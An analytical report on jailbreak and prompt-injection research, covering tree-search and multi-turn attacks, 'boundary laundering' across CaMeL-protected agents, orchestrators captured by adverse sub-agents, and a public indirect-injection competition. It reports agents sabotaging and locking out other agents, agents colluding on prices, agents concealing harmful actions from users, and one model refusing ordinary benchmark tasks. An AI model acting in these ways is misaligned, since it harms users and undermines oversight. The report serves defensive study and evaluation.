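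They also published 537 of the conversations, after removing sensitive material. All 537 are successes, so the number is not a count of attempts.

### Cisco's two studies

Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, has published two larger studies with automated attackers. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, and sent each one 1,024 single prompts. They then used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, to pursue 96 goals with five classes of tactic, in conversations that averaged five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each conversation had reached its goal. Cisco reports a total of 499 conversations across all models, but this is probably the number for each model, because 96 goals and five tactics make 480 combinations.

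| Open-weight model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |

The average attack success rate rose from 13.11% for single prompts to 64.21% for conversations. Cisco describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, although the ratios in its table range from 1.7 for Gemma to 8.5 for Phi-4. Cisco drew the single prompts at random from a proprietary database, while the conversations pursued a separate list of goals, which may have been easier or harder to reach.

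Repetition could account for much of the average increase. If one prompt succeeds 13.11% of the time, at least one of five independent tries succeeds about 50% of the time, and at least one of ten about 75%. The 64.21% average falls between these figures, which are upper estimates because some goals are harder than others. Repetition explains the results for some models better than for others. For Qwen3-32B, ten tries at its single-prompt rate would give at most 74%, below the 86.18% that Cisco measured, so either the conversation made the model less likely to refuse or the 96 goals were easier. For Gemma, the same calculation gives 81%, far above the measured rate.

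Based on technical reports, Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their developers' priorities. They say Google stresses safety, while Meta and Mistral leave more of it to whoever deploys the model. Model size may also be a cause. The Gemma model has about 1 billion parameters and the Llama model 70 billion, and a very small model may fail to write a useful harmful answer even when it doesn't refuse.

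In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) repeated the exercise on 15 proprietary models, using 2,006 single prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks for each.

| Proprietary model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
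| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Five Claude models | 2.19–3.64% | 11.16–16.20% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 looks about as safe as the Claude models in the first column, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against it more often than against any of them. The success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73% with multi-turn attacks. Success rates varied far more between models than between tactics. Averaged over the models, the rates for the five classes of tactic ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for personas, while the most and least exposed models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart within each class.

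Amazon's three Nova models did better in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, probably because the two tests contained different attacks. Cisco's team had chosen some of its single-turn prompts because they often succeed, and the Nova models may be particularly weak against those. Extra turns can't protect a model from a competent attacker, who could open the conversation with whichever single prompt works best.

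The comparison between the two Grok settings is cleaner because the attacks and the scoring stayed the same. With reasoning on, the model works through a request before answering, and its multi-turn rate fell by almost 45 points. This result covers only one model, so it does not establish that reasoning protects others.

The two tables report success rates in different units. Chang and colleagues counted successes per conversation, while Conley and Chang counted them per attack, with an average of 4.8 attacks per conversation. For Claude Opus 4.5, a rate of 11.16% per attack could mean that anywhere from about 11% to 54% of conversations contained a success, depending on how much the successes clustered. Attacks within one conversation are also unlikely to be independent, so the published margins of error are probably too narrow.

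When Cisco announced the second study, it concluded that protection has to move outside the model and presented the findings as a basis for its product Cisco AI Defense. This commercial interest does not make the measurements wrong, but Cisco chose the attacks and defined success, and Conley and Chang took the success labels from an existing data set without rechecking them.

### Long conversations or repeated attempts

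In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used automated methods to attack three Claude models with 7,826 prohibited requests. The study first appeared in June 2026, and a later version added Fable 5.1. In the strongest method, tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, a scorer rates the target's replies, and the attacker refines the most promising versions for up to three steps. Another method sends one persuasive message, and a third applies fixed disguises, such as encoding the request. Franco counted an apparent success only if at least four of a panel of five models from different companies confirmed it.

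| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

A fourth method, which refines a prompt in a loop, reached 7.66% on Opus 4.8 and 4.70% on Fable 5, but those runs were incomplete. Fable 5.1 was also tested against a newer attacking model than the other two, so its higher rates may partly reflect a stronger attacker.

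The first step of the tree search produced just over half of the successes, with 247 of 477 against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. These totals differ from the confirmed counts of 393 and 685, and Franco doesn't explain why. The design accounts for some of the pattern. The search has only three steps and stops when it succeeds, so even an attacker with the same chance at every step would record the most successes at the first, when no goals have dropped out. The result shows that an attacker often needs little effort, but not that the models' refusals would hold against a longer search.

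Franco's tree search makes repeated separate attempts rather than holding a long conversation with the target. It uses the method from *Tree of Attacks* (2023), which adds branches and pruning to a design that Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). In that design, one model refines prompts for another. The attacking model has the full history of attempts, but the target answers each prompt "without context or history", so every prompt in Franco's search reaches the target as a new request. Franco recommends that defenders monitor multi-turn interactions, but the experiment better supports looking for related requests across separate conversations from the same account.

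The equal-budget comparison by Zhang and colleagues separates the two effects better. They ran five multi-turn methods with up to 50 messages, and again with at most ten messages, three retries per turn and no restarts. Against GPT-5, the most successful method achieved 81.1% of goals with the larger budget and 45.9% with the smaller one. A method based on gradual escalation went from 24.1% to 24.8%, so it evidently worked about as well without restarts.

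A more direct test would run the same attacker twice with the same goals and number of messages, keeping the conversation history in one run and erasing it before each message in the other. None of these studies includes that comparison. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer by comparing scripted conversations with single prompts written for the same goals. The conversations did better, and their advantage grew with the number of turns, reaching 44.8 points in one category of harm. However, the conversations had been chosen because they had already succeeded against other models, and a different program wrote the single prompts. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better attacks rather than from spreading them over several turns.

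### Five test sets, one model

Song and colleagues built MultiBreak mainly as a larger collection of attacks. It has 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. They trained models to write attacks, ran the attacks against several targets, and kept the conversations that succeeded often enough. They then compared it with four older collections, including the human jailbreaks from 2024, on the same models. The results for GPT-4.1-mini, with one run of each conversation, show how far the score depends on the collection and on the judge:

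| Test set | Llama Guard as judge | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 1.9% | 55.2% |
| RedQueen | 6.2% | 58.2% |
| SafeDialBench | 7.8% | 63.9% |
| Human jailbreaks (2024) | 40.2% | 70.1% |
| MultiBreak | 74.8% | 80.4% |

The same model looks almost immune on one test set and badly exposed on another when Llama Guard is the judge, but exposed on all five when GPT-4o-mini is. Depending on the judge and test set, a developer could truthfully report 1.9% or 80.4%.

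MultiBreak's scores are high partly because it was built from attacks that had already worked. It contains few weak attacks, so it is useful for finding flaws but not for estimating how often a typical attacker succeeds. Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini also helped choose the conversations they later judged. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which had no part in the selection, judged the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, MultiBreak scored 59.3% and one of the older collections scored 60.4%.

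The number of runs affects the score here too. When Song and colleagues allowed ten runs of each conversation, the score for RedQueen under GPT-4o-mini rose from 58.2% to 93.0%.

### Who decides that an attack worked

People checked a sample of the verdicts in the MultiBreak study. On replies from a small DeepSeek model, the GPT judge agreed with the human checkers only 13.4% of the time. It raised no false alarms in that sample, so all its errors were successful attacks that it missed, and the checkers must have considered at least 86.6% of the replies harmful. On replies from GPT-4.1-mini, the same judge agreed with people 91.3% of the time. If this judge were used to rank the two models, the ranking would reflect its uneven accuracy more than any difference between the models.

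Llama Guard made the opposite error, wrongly flagging 60% of the harmless DeepSeek replies. It still agreed with people on 77.2% of all the DeepSeek replies, mainly because most were harmful, so a judge that flags nearly everything would usually be right. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.145.

A judge has more chances to make a mistake in a conversation than on a single reply. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 single replies. An early version of Llama Guard had a false-alarm rate of 7%, tied for second-lowest, but missed 47% of the real successes. If a judge with that false-alarm rate made errors independently, and the test stopped at the first reply it flagged, a conversation with ten harmless replies would have a 52% chance of counting as a successful attack. Real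 errors are not fully independent, but Nguyen and colleagues also warn that picking the best of many responses can amplify false positives. Testers should therefore check a judge on whole conversations, together with the test's rule for when to stop.

Requiring several judges to agree removes some false alarms. Zhang and colleagues rescored their larger-budget runs and required three judges to agree. One method's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 71.1% to 12.0%, while the rate for gradual escalation fell only from 24.1% to 19.0%. When they also applied the smaller budget, gradual escalation rose from last place among the five methods to second against GPT-5, and came first against the other three models.

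A panel's results still depend on its members and its voting rule. Franco first used three judges but replaced them because one confirmed at least 99% of the flagged attacks, so the panel was little safeguard. The five new judges also disagree widely. On the same 6,840 flagged attacks, GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20.0%. For Opus 4.8, the combined rate for tree search and persuasion is 10.39% if one vote is enough, 5.76% if four are needed and 1.37% if all five must agree. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, but Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than Fable 5.1 under the two most lenient rules and a lower one under the rest.

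The panel reviewed only attacks that a first scorer had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not find successes the scorer had missed. In a small manual check of unanimous verdicts on Fable 5.1, Franco found that about a fifth of the replies began by refusing, warning or explaining, and that most of these then gave the harmful content. A judge that read only the opening would record those replies as refusals, so replies have to be read in full.

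*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes judging jailbreaks through several simpler tasks instead of a single verdict, though this misses some successful jailbreaks. Its experiments covered only final, single-turn replies from small models, so they do not show whether the method would catch harm that builds up over several replies.

### Conversation length and missing safeguards

Most automated tests end after a few turns. The successful human conversations from 2024 ran from two to 34 turns, so a ten-turn limit would have cut off at least the longest. A real attacker may also need only one harmful answer and can spend days on it, whereas the red teamers had half an hour for each of 240 goals. A low success rate under a short limit is therefore weak evidence that a product would resist a patient attacker. More turns don't necessarily mean more danger, though. Li and colleagues found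 no consistent relation between how often a defence failed and how long successful attacks took, with average times between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes.

Missing safeguards have the opposite effect, raising the scores above what a deployed product might show. Conley and Chang tested models without a finished product's system instructions, content filters or custom software. Franco did not model output filters or monitoring, and Li and colleagues added no separate guard models. Outside researchers often have access only to a programming interface. Developers can test configurations closer to their products, and OpenAI runs its own multi-turn evaluation.

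Even that interface may not isolate the model. Zhang and colleagues caution that results for proprietary models can include the effects of the provider's safeguards. In Franco's data, Fable 5 returned some text for only 56.1% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Models usually refuse in words, so a provider's filter may have produced some of the empty replies, though Franco treats them as the model declining to engage.

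Among tree-search attempts that received a non-empty reply, the success rate was 10.13% for Opus 4.8 and 9.74% for Fable 5, so most of Fable 5's advantage disappears. With a single persuasive message, the gap remains, at 3.07% for Opus 4.8 and 0.69% for Fable 5. If a filter caused the empty replies, a company that deploys Fable 5 without it could lose much of the protection against tree search that the headline figures suggest.

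## Experiments on agents that pass work to one another

When a user attacks a model directly, the transcript contains both the attack and the harmful reply. In a team of agents, the agent that does the damage may see the attack only as another agent's report. If a planted sentence leads the research agent in the earlier example to report new bank details, the payments agent may pay the attacker. A test that checks only the final state will record the wrong payment, but it won't show developers whether to fix the research agent's reading, the orchestrator's checking or the payments agent's permissions. In Paul and Nandy's six-agent test, for instance, success depended only on what the target agent did. A test also has to record which agent introduced the claim, which relied on it and which acted.

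### Whose advice the orchestrator follows

An orchestrator usually chooses among sub-agents by their descriptions, which may give the model's name, its developer's model family, and its price tier. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a benchmark that tests whether these labels also affect whose advice the orchestrator acts on.

Each task gives the orchestrator four sub-agents. Three serve the user, and the fourth has a private adverse goal, which is to ignore the risk, pursue the attack or seek authority over the work. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so every change passes through a sub-agent that it authorised. There are 30 risk scenarios, including poisoned skills, injected web pages and poisoned memory. Each comes in 63 versions, which combine seven ways of displaying identities, three adverse goals and three rules on how many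 sub-agents to consult, for a total of 1,890 tasks. Mao and colleagues ran them on 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrator models with one of three harnesses (the software that runs the agents). Of 30,240 runs, 27,826 were valid, meaning that the orchestrator consulted the required number of sub-agents.

Changing only the label is a good way to isolate misplaced trust. An orchestrator that prefers a strong model to a weak one may be choosing sensibly. But if it moves the work to another sub-agent when two sub-agents swap labels, while the models, instructions and task stay the same, the label must have caused the change, because neither sub-agent has become more competent or honest.

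TrustFork only partly achieves this. Each version of a task comes with one of four line-ups of models, and the line-up can change along with the label. Both change in all three of the paper's worked examples, where a new label moves control to the adverse sub-agent. The averages below, for the eight systems that use the OpenCode harness, may therefore partly reflect the different line-ups.

| Share of tasks in which the adverse sub-agent... | True family labels | Reversed family labels |
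|---|---|---|
| supplies the orchestrator with its risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| receives part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| gives the response that mainly guides the decision | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| gives the response that governs execution | 18.1% | 25.3% |

The first row shows the largest effect and is the hardest to interpret. The orchestrator must consult all four sub-agents, including the adverse one, in about a third of the tasks, so the 25.9% must refer to something narrower than consultation or to only some of the tasks. The last row measures something closer to actual harm, and the difference there is about seven points. Swapping the displayed names of two models also raised the adverse sub-agent's share of tasks from 64.2% to 79.1%. Reversing the tier labels changed that share only slightly, and in different directions for different systems.

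Each system receives eight scores from 0 to 100. Two cover the sub-agents' responses (task failure and safety risk), and two cover the final state (harm and lost usefulness). The other four cover the orchestration (authority given without support, missed risks, missing or late checks, and failure to revise after new evidence). A DeepSeek model graded the runs on scales from 0 to 5, so a harm score of 20 does not mean that 20% of runs ended in harm. On 96 runs that experts also graded, the model's grades agreed fairly well with theirs (Cohen's kappa between 0.70 and 0.80).

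Among runs in which some evidence contradicts the adverse sub-agent's recommendation, the captured authority rate is the share in which the orchestrator still adopts the recommendation or lets that sub-agent's response govern execution. It averaged 72.0% across the 16 systems and ranged from 48.0% to 100%. However, the paper's breakdown of threats lists only 760 runs in which authority persisted after contradiction, under 3% of the total. If that count uses the same definition, the average is based on roughly a thousand contradicted runs, and the 100% rate for one system may be based on only a few dozen.

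The results suggest that a low harm score is poor evidence of sound delegation. Two Kimi models had harm scores of 12.6 and 13.6 but capture rates of 92% and 100%. Mao and colleagues go further and write that capture is most frequent in the systems with the least harm, but another system had a harm score of 13.4 and a capture rate of 66.7%, and the system with the most harm had a capture rate of 90.9%.

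Among tasks with at least one unsafe response, requiring the orchestrator to consult all four sub-agents cut unsafe adoption from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share in which the risk spread fell by only five points. The timing of the correction seems to matter more. When contradicting evidence arrived and the orchestrator corrected course before its first action, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when the correction came later. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of cases when the correction came from the same model family, but in only 3.3% when it came from a different one.

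Mao and colleagues also tried three defences, all with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 scores, although harm in the final state rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Certifying that the labels were genuine increased harm in all three, including from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode. A genuine label doesn't rule out tampered instructions. Requiring a check before any change improved most scores in OpenCode and in Pi, another harness, but worsened six of eight in OpenClaw. Across the systems tested with OpenClaw, a safer response reached the orchestrator in only 20.0% of tasks, so a check often had no safer response to draw on.

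### When data becomes an instruction

In TrustFork, the attacker controls a sub-agent's context or its label. An outsider who can only plant text in a document has to get that text past the agent that reads it. CaMeL, a defence designed for single agents, blocks this by splitting the agent into two models. The planning model sees the user's request but no outside content, and writes a program that fixes the possible tool calls. The second model reads the outside content and produces values such as a summary, but has no tools. Planted text can corrupt a value or influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new tool call.

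Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that a team can still be vulnerable when every agent has this defence. They asked three such agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the orchestrator ran the same programs as without the attack. But the orchestrator put the summary, which contained the planted text, into its message to the notification agent, which treats such messages as its user's instructions. The notification agent's planning model read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

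They also prove that the problem is general for teams in which agents call one another as tools. The proof assumes that a user can ask an agent to call any of its tools and use the result in a later call. If an agent with a tool that returns untrusted content also has a sub-agent, some request will make it include that content in the sub-agent's instructions. If it has only a parent, the parent can receive the content and include it in a second call to the same agent. In both cases, an agent's plan then depends on untrusted text. The proof shows only that at least one request is vulnerable.

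Their remedy, Multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries a written instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The other carries named values, which the receiving agent's program can fetch while running but its planning model never sees. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. For example, an orchestrator could tell the notification agent to send the supplied summary and pass the summary itself as a named value.

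To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark with simulated workplace, banking, Slack and travel tools. Their version, MultiAgentDojo, has an orchestrator that divides each task among two to four specialised sub-agents. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 949 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

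| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The 0% result comes from running each scenario once with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, so it does not cover an attacker who adapts to the defence. Even for those attacks, zero successes in 949 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. The advantage over protecting each agent separately comes from about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, all of which were boundary laundering. That count probably understates the weakness, because the attacks came from a single-agent benchmark and nobody aimed them at the boundary between agents.

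Even with this design, planted text can falsify a summary or influence which of the program's existing branches runs. CaMeL can add security policies that restrict where data may go, but these experiments used none. The software that tracks values can miss some indirect dependencies, so the implementation may not always enforce the rule that the guarantee depends on.

Agents completed considerably fewer tasks with these defenses. On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, average success was 79.5% without CaMeL, 57.9% with CaMeL in each agent and 54.7% with Multi-CaMeL. Moving from CaMeL in each agent to Multi-CaMeL therefore lowered success by only 3.2 points there, but it lowered success by 8.7 points on MultiAgentDojo with no attack present. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any results. For GPT-5.5,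 Multi-CaMeL lowered task success on MultiAgentDojo from 86.6% to 66.0%, while the attack success rate was zero with or without it. A developer using that model would need results against adaptive attackers to judge whether the protection justifies the drop in task success.

### Failures with no attacker

Groups of agents can also do damage when every instruction is legitimate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model, initially unaware of one another, each had to migrate the same software to a different programming language. All the models tested soon treated the other agents' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it, for example by disabling accounts and repeatedly stopping the others' programs.

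Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing out the others or never settled. In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce, so a test that recorded only the ending would miss the lockout.

In other experiments, agents sharing a job queue flooded it. In one run they submitted 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Agents acting as competing sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched each other's prices through the public listings when they didn't. In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held private facts that pointed to the right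 one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent relied on four sources, one of which was scripted to give false reports at a fixed rate. At higher rates, Mythos 5 still made the right routing decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Telling agents to be more suspicious might help here, but it could worsen the previous problem, in which the group disregards the one member who has the decisive facts.

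These experiments mostly placed groups of identical Claude models in situations designed to expose problems, so the figures don't indicate how often such failures occur in products. Other companies' models have similar problems. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated environments where several people share a resource, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget, while making agents read their messages before ordering prevented some of the food orders from failing.

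A map that starts from hostile inputs would contain none of these failures. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) is a guide for organisations that control all the agents they deploy. It starts from the premise that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, and lists six failure modes to look for. Testers can also work backwards from each harmful action and ask which ordinary conditions could lead to it. In the three-agent example, two employees might give conflicting orders about the same invoice. The product could then make a wrong payment even if every web page and email it had read was harmless.

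### Tracing a failure to one step

When several agents contribute to a failure, developers have to decide which step to fix, and researchers define that step in different ways. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) defines it as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was responsible for catching an error and missed it, this definition attributes the failure to that agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai et al., 2026) defines it as the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run. Suppose the research agent reports false bank details and a checking agent approves them. The first definition attributes the failure to the checking agent, and the second attributes it to the research agent. Both agents may need fixing, so anyone who names only one step in a security report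 should state which definition they used.

Locating the step automatically is still difficult. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three systems and had a language-model agent examine the records. When the records contained only what each agent had written, it found the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. Adding each agent's inputs and the system's configuration raised these figures to 66% and 30%. Replaying parts of the run to test possible causes raised step accuracy to 33%. Some of the remaining errors may reflect real ambiguity, since the human experts often disagreed about the step before settling on final labels.

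Liao and colleagues trace how wrong information moves from step to step, to separate the step that introduced an error from those that only repeat it. On another collection of failures, their method identified the exact step in 32.8% of runs by a hand-designed team and the right agent in 74.1%. For automatically assembled teams, the figures were 50.0% and 66.7%. With such a tool, developers can usually find which agent to examine, but they will still have to read the records to find the step.

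Planted instructions may be easier to trace than ordinary mistakes. *AgentTracer* (2026) found the point of entry in 94 of 100 indirect injection attacks. But the attack chains averaged four tool calls and did not necessarily pass through several agents, and the tracing started from an event already marked as anomalous. In a red-team exercise, the testers know the entry point because they planted the text. They mainly need to find where the attack should have stopped, which requires a record of what each agent received and wrote.

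### Simulated tools and fixed teams

The tools in MultiAgentDojo are simulations, and TrustFork combines real file changes in isolated workspaces with mock services. These setups make dangerous actions safe to test and runs easy to repeat, but they leave out some of a real product's protections, such as a colleague who notices an odd message. Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Fable 5 refused 52 of MultiAgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks even when no attack was present, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the benchmark with prompt injection. Its low attack success rate may therefore be partly due to refusing the tasks altogether.

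The team structures are simple too. Every TrustFork task has four sub-agents, and none of them can delegate further. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee applies only when each sub-agent has one parent and all communication runs between parent and child. It does not yet extend to agents that talk as equals or share a memory, so it wouldn't cover the route in the three-agent example where the research agent's notes reach the mail agent directly. It also wouldn't cover a shared message board like the one in an OpenAI evaluation, where agents used exploits that other agents had posted, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Microsoft's test of a live agent network comes closer to these conditions.

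Few experiments vary which agents are on the team. In one system that Chen and colleagues studied, which assembles a new team for each task, the decisive errors were spread throughout the run. In another, which has fixed roles and was given tasks from the same two benchmarks, the decisive errors clustered near the start. Checking mainly the initial plan might therefore suit a fixed team better than a changing one. However, these errors were ordinary failures, not the results of attacks. Neither TrustFork nor MultiAgentDojo tests an attack in which a new agent joins partway through a task, when the orchestrator has the agent's label but no record of its earlier work.

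## Human testers and automated attackers

Most of the experiments on teams of agents replayed existing attacks. Before a release, developers also need new attacks aimed at their own product. They get these from people they hire or invite, and increasingly from models they train for the purpose.

Human testers mainly contribute ideas about what to attack. A tester who has worked in accounts knows which changes to an invoice would go unnoticed, and may think of a harmful action that the threat model left out. Outside testers of GPT-4o's speech feature came across cases where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. An automated attacker working through a fixed list of goals would have missed this unless someone had put it on the list.

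Automated attackers can try one scenario hundreds of times and repeat the whole test on every new version. Each successful attack can also become a training example for the next model. *GPT‑Red* (2026), the post that introduced OpenAI's automated attacker, says the company built it mainly because human exercises find weaknesses before release but cannot supply enough varied attacks to train a model on.

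### A competition with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models over three weeks for a share of $40,000. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition, and its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and AI developers, some of whose models were targets. The organisers gave the models random names for each participant, so nobody could single out a particular company's model.

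Participants worked through 41 scenarios in three settings. Tool-use agents called functions for jobs such as shopping or home automation, coding agents worked in software repositories, and computer-use agents operated web pages through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario specified the user's harmless request, the place where the attacker could plant text, and the harmful action. The harmful action resembled the agent's real work. For example, an agent checking for urgent email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

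In 32 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The reply mattered because most users read the final answer and not the log of tool calls. Seven other scenarios checked only the action, and two checked only the reply. Ordinary code checked the action, while a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7.

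After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

| Setting | Scenarios | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

The rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came in at 1.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% and Kimi K2 at 4.8%. These are shares of attempts. Counted by scenario, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. (The results leave out four scenarios from a pilot round.)

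Requiring concealment lowers the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. For Opus 4.5, 23.7% of harmful actions also passed the check on the reply, which implies that it acted in roughly 2% of attempts. The rates of harmful action, whether hidden or not, are more relevant to a company that fears an irreversible action such as a payment, because a user who learns about the payment afterwards may still not get the money back.

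Other features of the design push the rates up. Participants saw the conversation so far and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger, which a real attacker would usually have to guess. The organisers asked developers to switch off filters that normally protect some models, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That bound holds only for attackers of similar skill and persistence, and it doesn't cover attacks that build up over several turns, which the rules excluded.

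### Repeated winners and the benchmark

For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition. Much of this growth could have come from participants reusing attacks that already worked rather than finding new weaknesses. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One template, which presents the situation to the agent as a simulation, worked with minor edits in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant submitted every version that the researchers grouped together. Since the organisers removed only exact duplicates, each edited version counted as a separate success.

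Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, taking up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. The cap limits how much one prolific participant can dominate the benchmark, but it doesn't balance the number of attacks per model. The benchmark includes 344 attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 against Opus 4.5, because so few attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded.

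When the researchers replayed the collection, success rates ranged from 2.5% to 53% depending on the target. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers caution that the results may exaggerate how well attacks transfer, because participants could adapt a winning attack from one model to another. Even so, a collection with a few attacks that beat a strong model may be a harder test than one with hundreds that beat a weak model.

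Once recorded, the attacks form a static test set. Gray Swan keeps most of their text private and plans to run new competitions every quarter, which should keep the benchmark useful for longer. It also gives each developer the attacks that succeeded against its models, to help it improve its defences. This is sensible, but a later model may then score well on these attacks because it was trained on them.

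### Bug bounties

A competition lasts a few weeks, but a product may change every day, and bug bounties allow similar testing to continue. A company publishes rules on which products and flaws the bounty covers, outsiders search whenever they like, and the company pays for valid reports. Testers usually attack the live product, with its filters and permissions in place. They pick their own goals instead of working through set scenarios, so they can find attack paths that no test designer had listed.

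A bug bounty programme can't provide an attack success rate, because the company receives reports of successes but generally can't tell how many people tried and failed. A month with few reports may mean that the product has improved or that another company is offering better rewards. Programmes also commonly pay only the first person to report a flaw, which discourages duplicate reports but hides how many people could have found it.

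Attacks on language models can also be hard for the company to reproduce. In Gray Swan's competition, winning attacks did not always work when the researchers ran them again on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, the paper reports only that at least half of the repeats succeeded. A bounty reviewer could wrongly close a report after one failed attempt to reproduce the attack. If the attack uses stored memory, the reviewer also needs to know what the memory contained during the original attack.

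### Training a model to attack

In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker that grew out of its work on the Atlas browser agent. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to train a language model to plant instructions where the agent would read them. Before committing to a draft, the attacker could test it in a simulator, which ran the agent on the draft and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker used this record to revise the draft. This gave it an advantage over outsiders, who cannot see the agent's reasoning.

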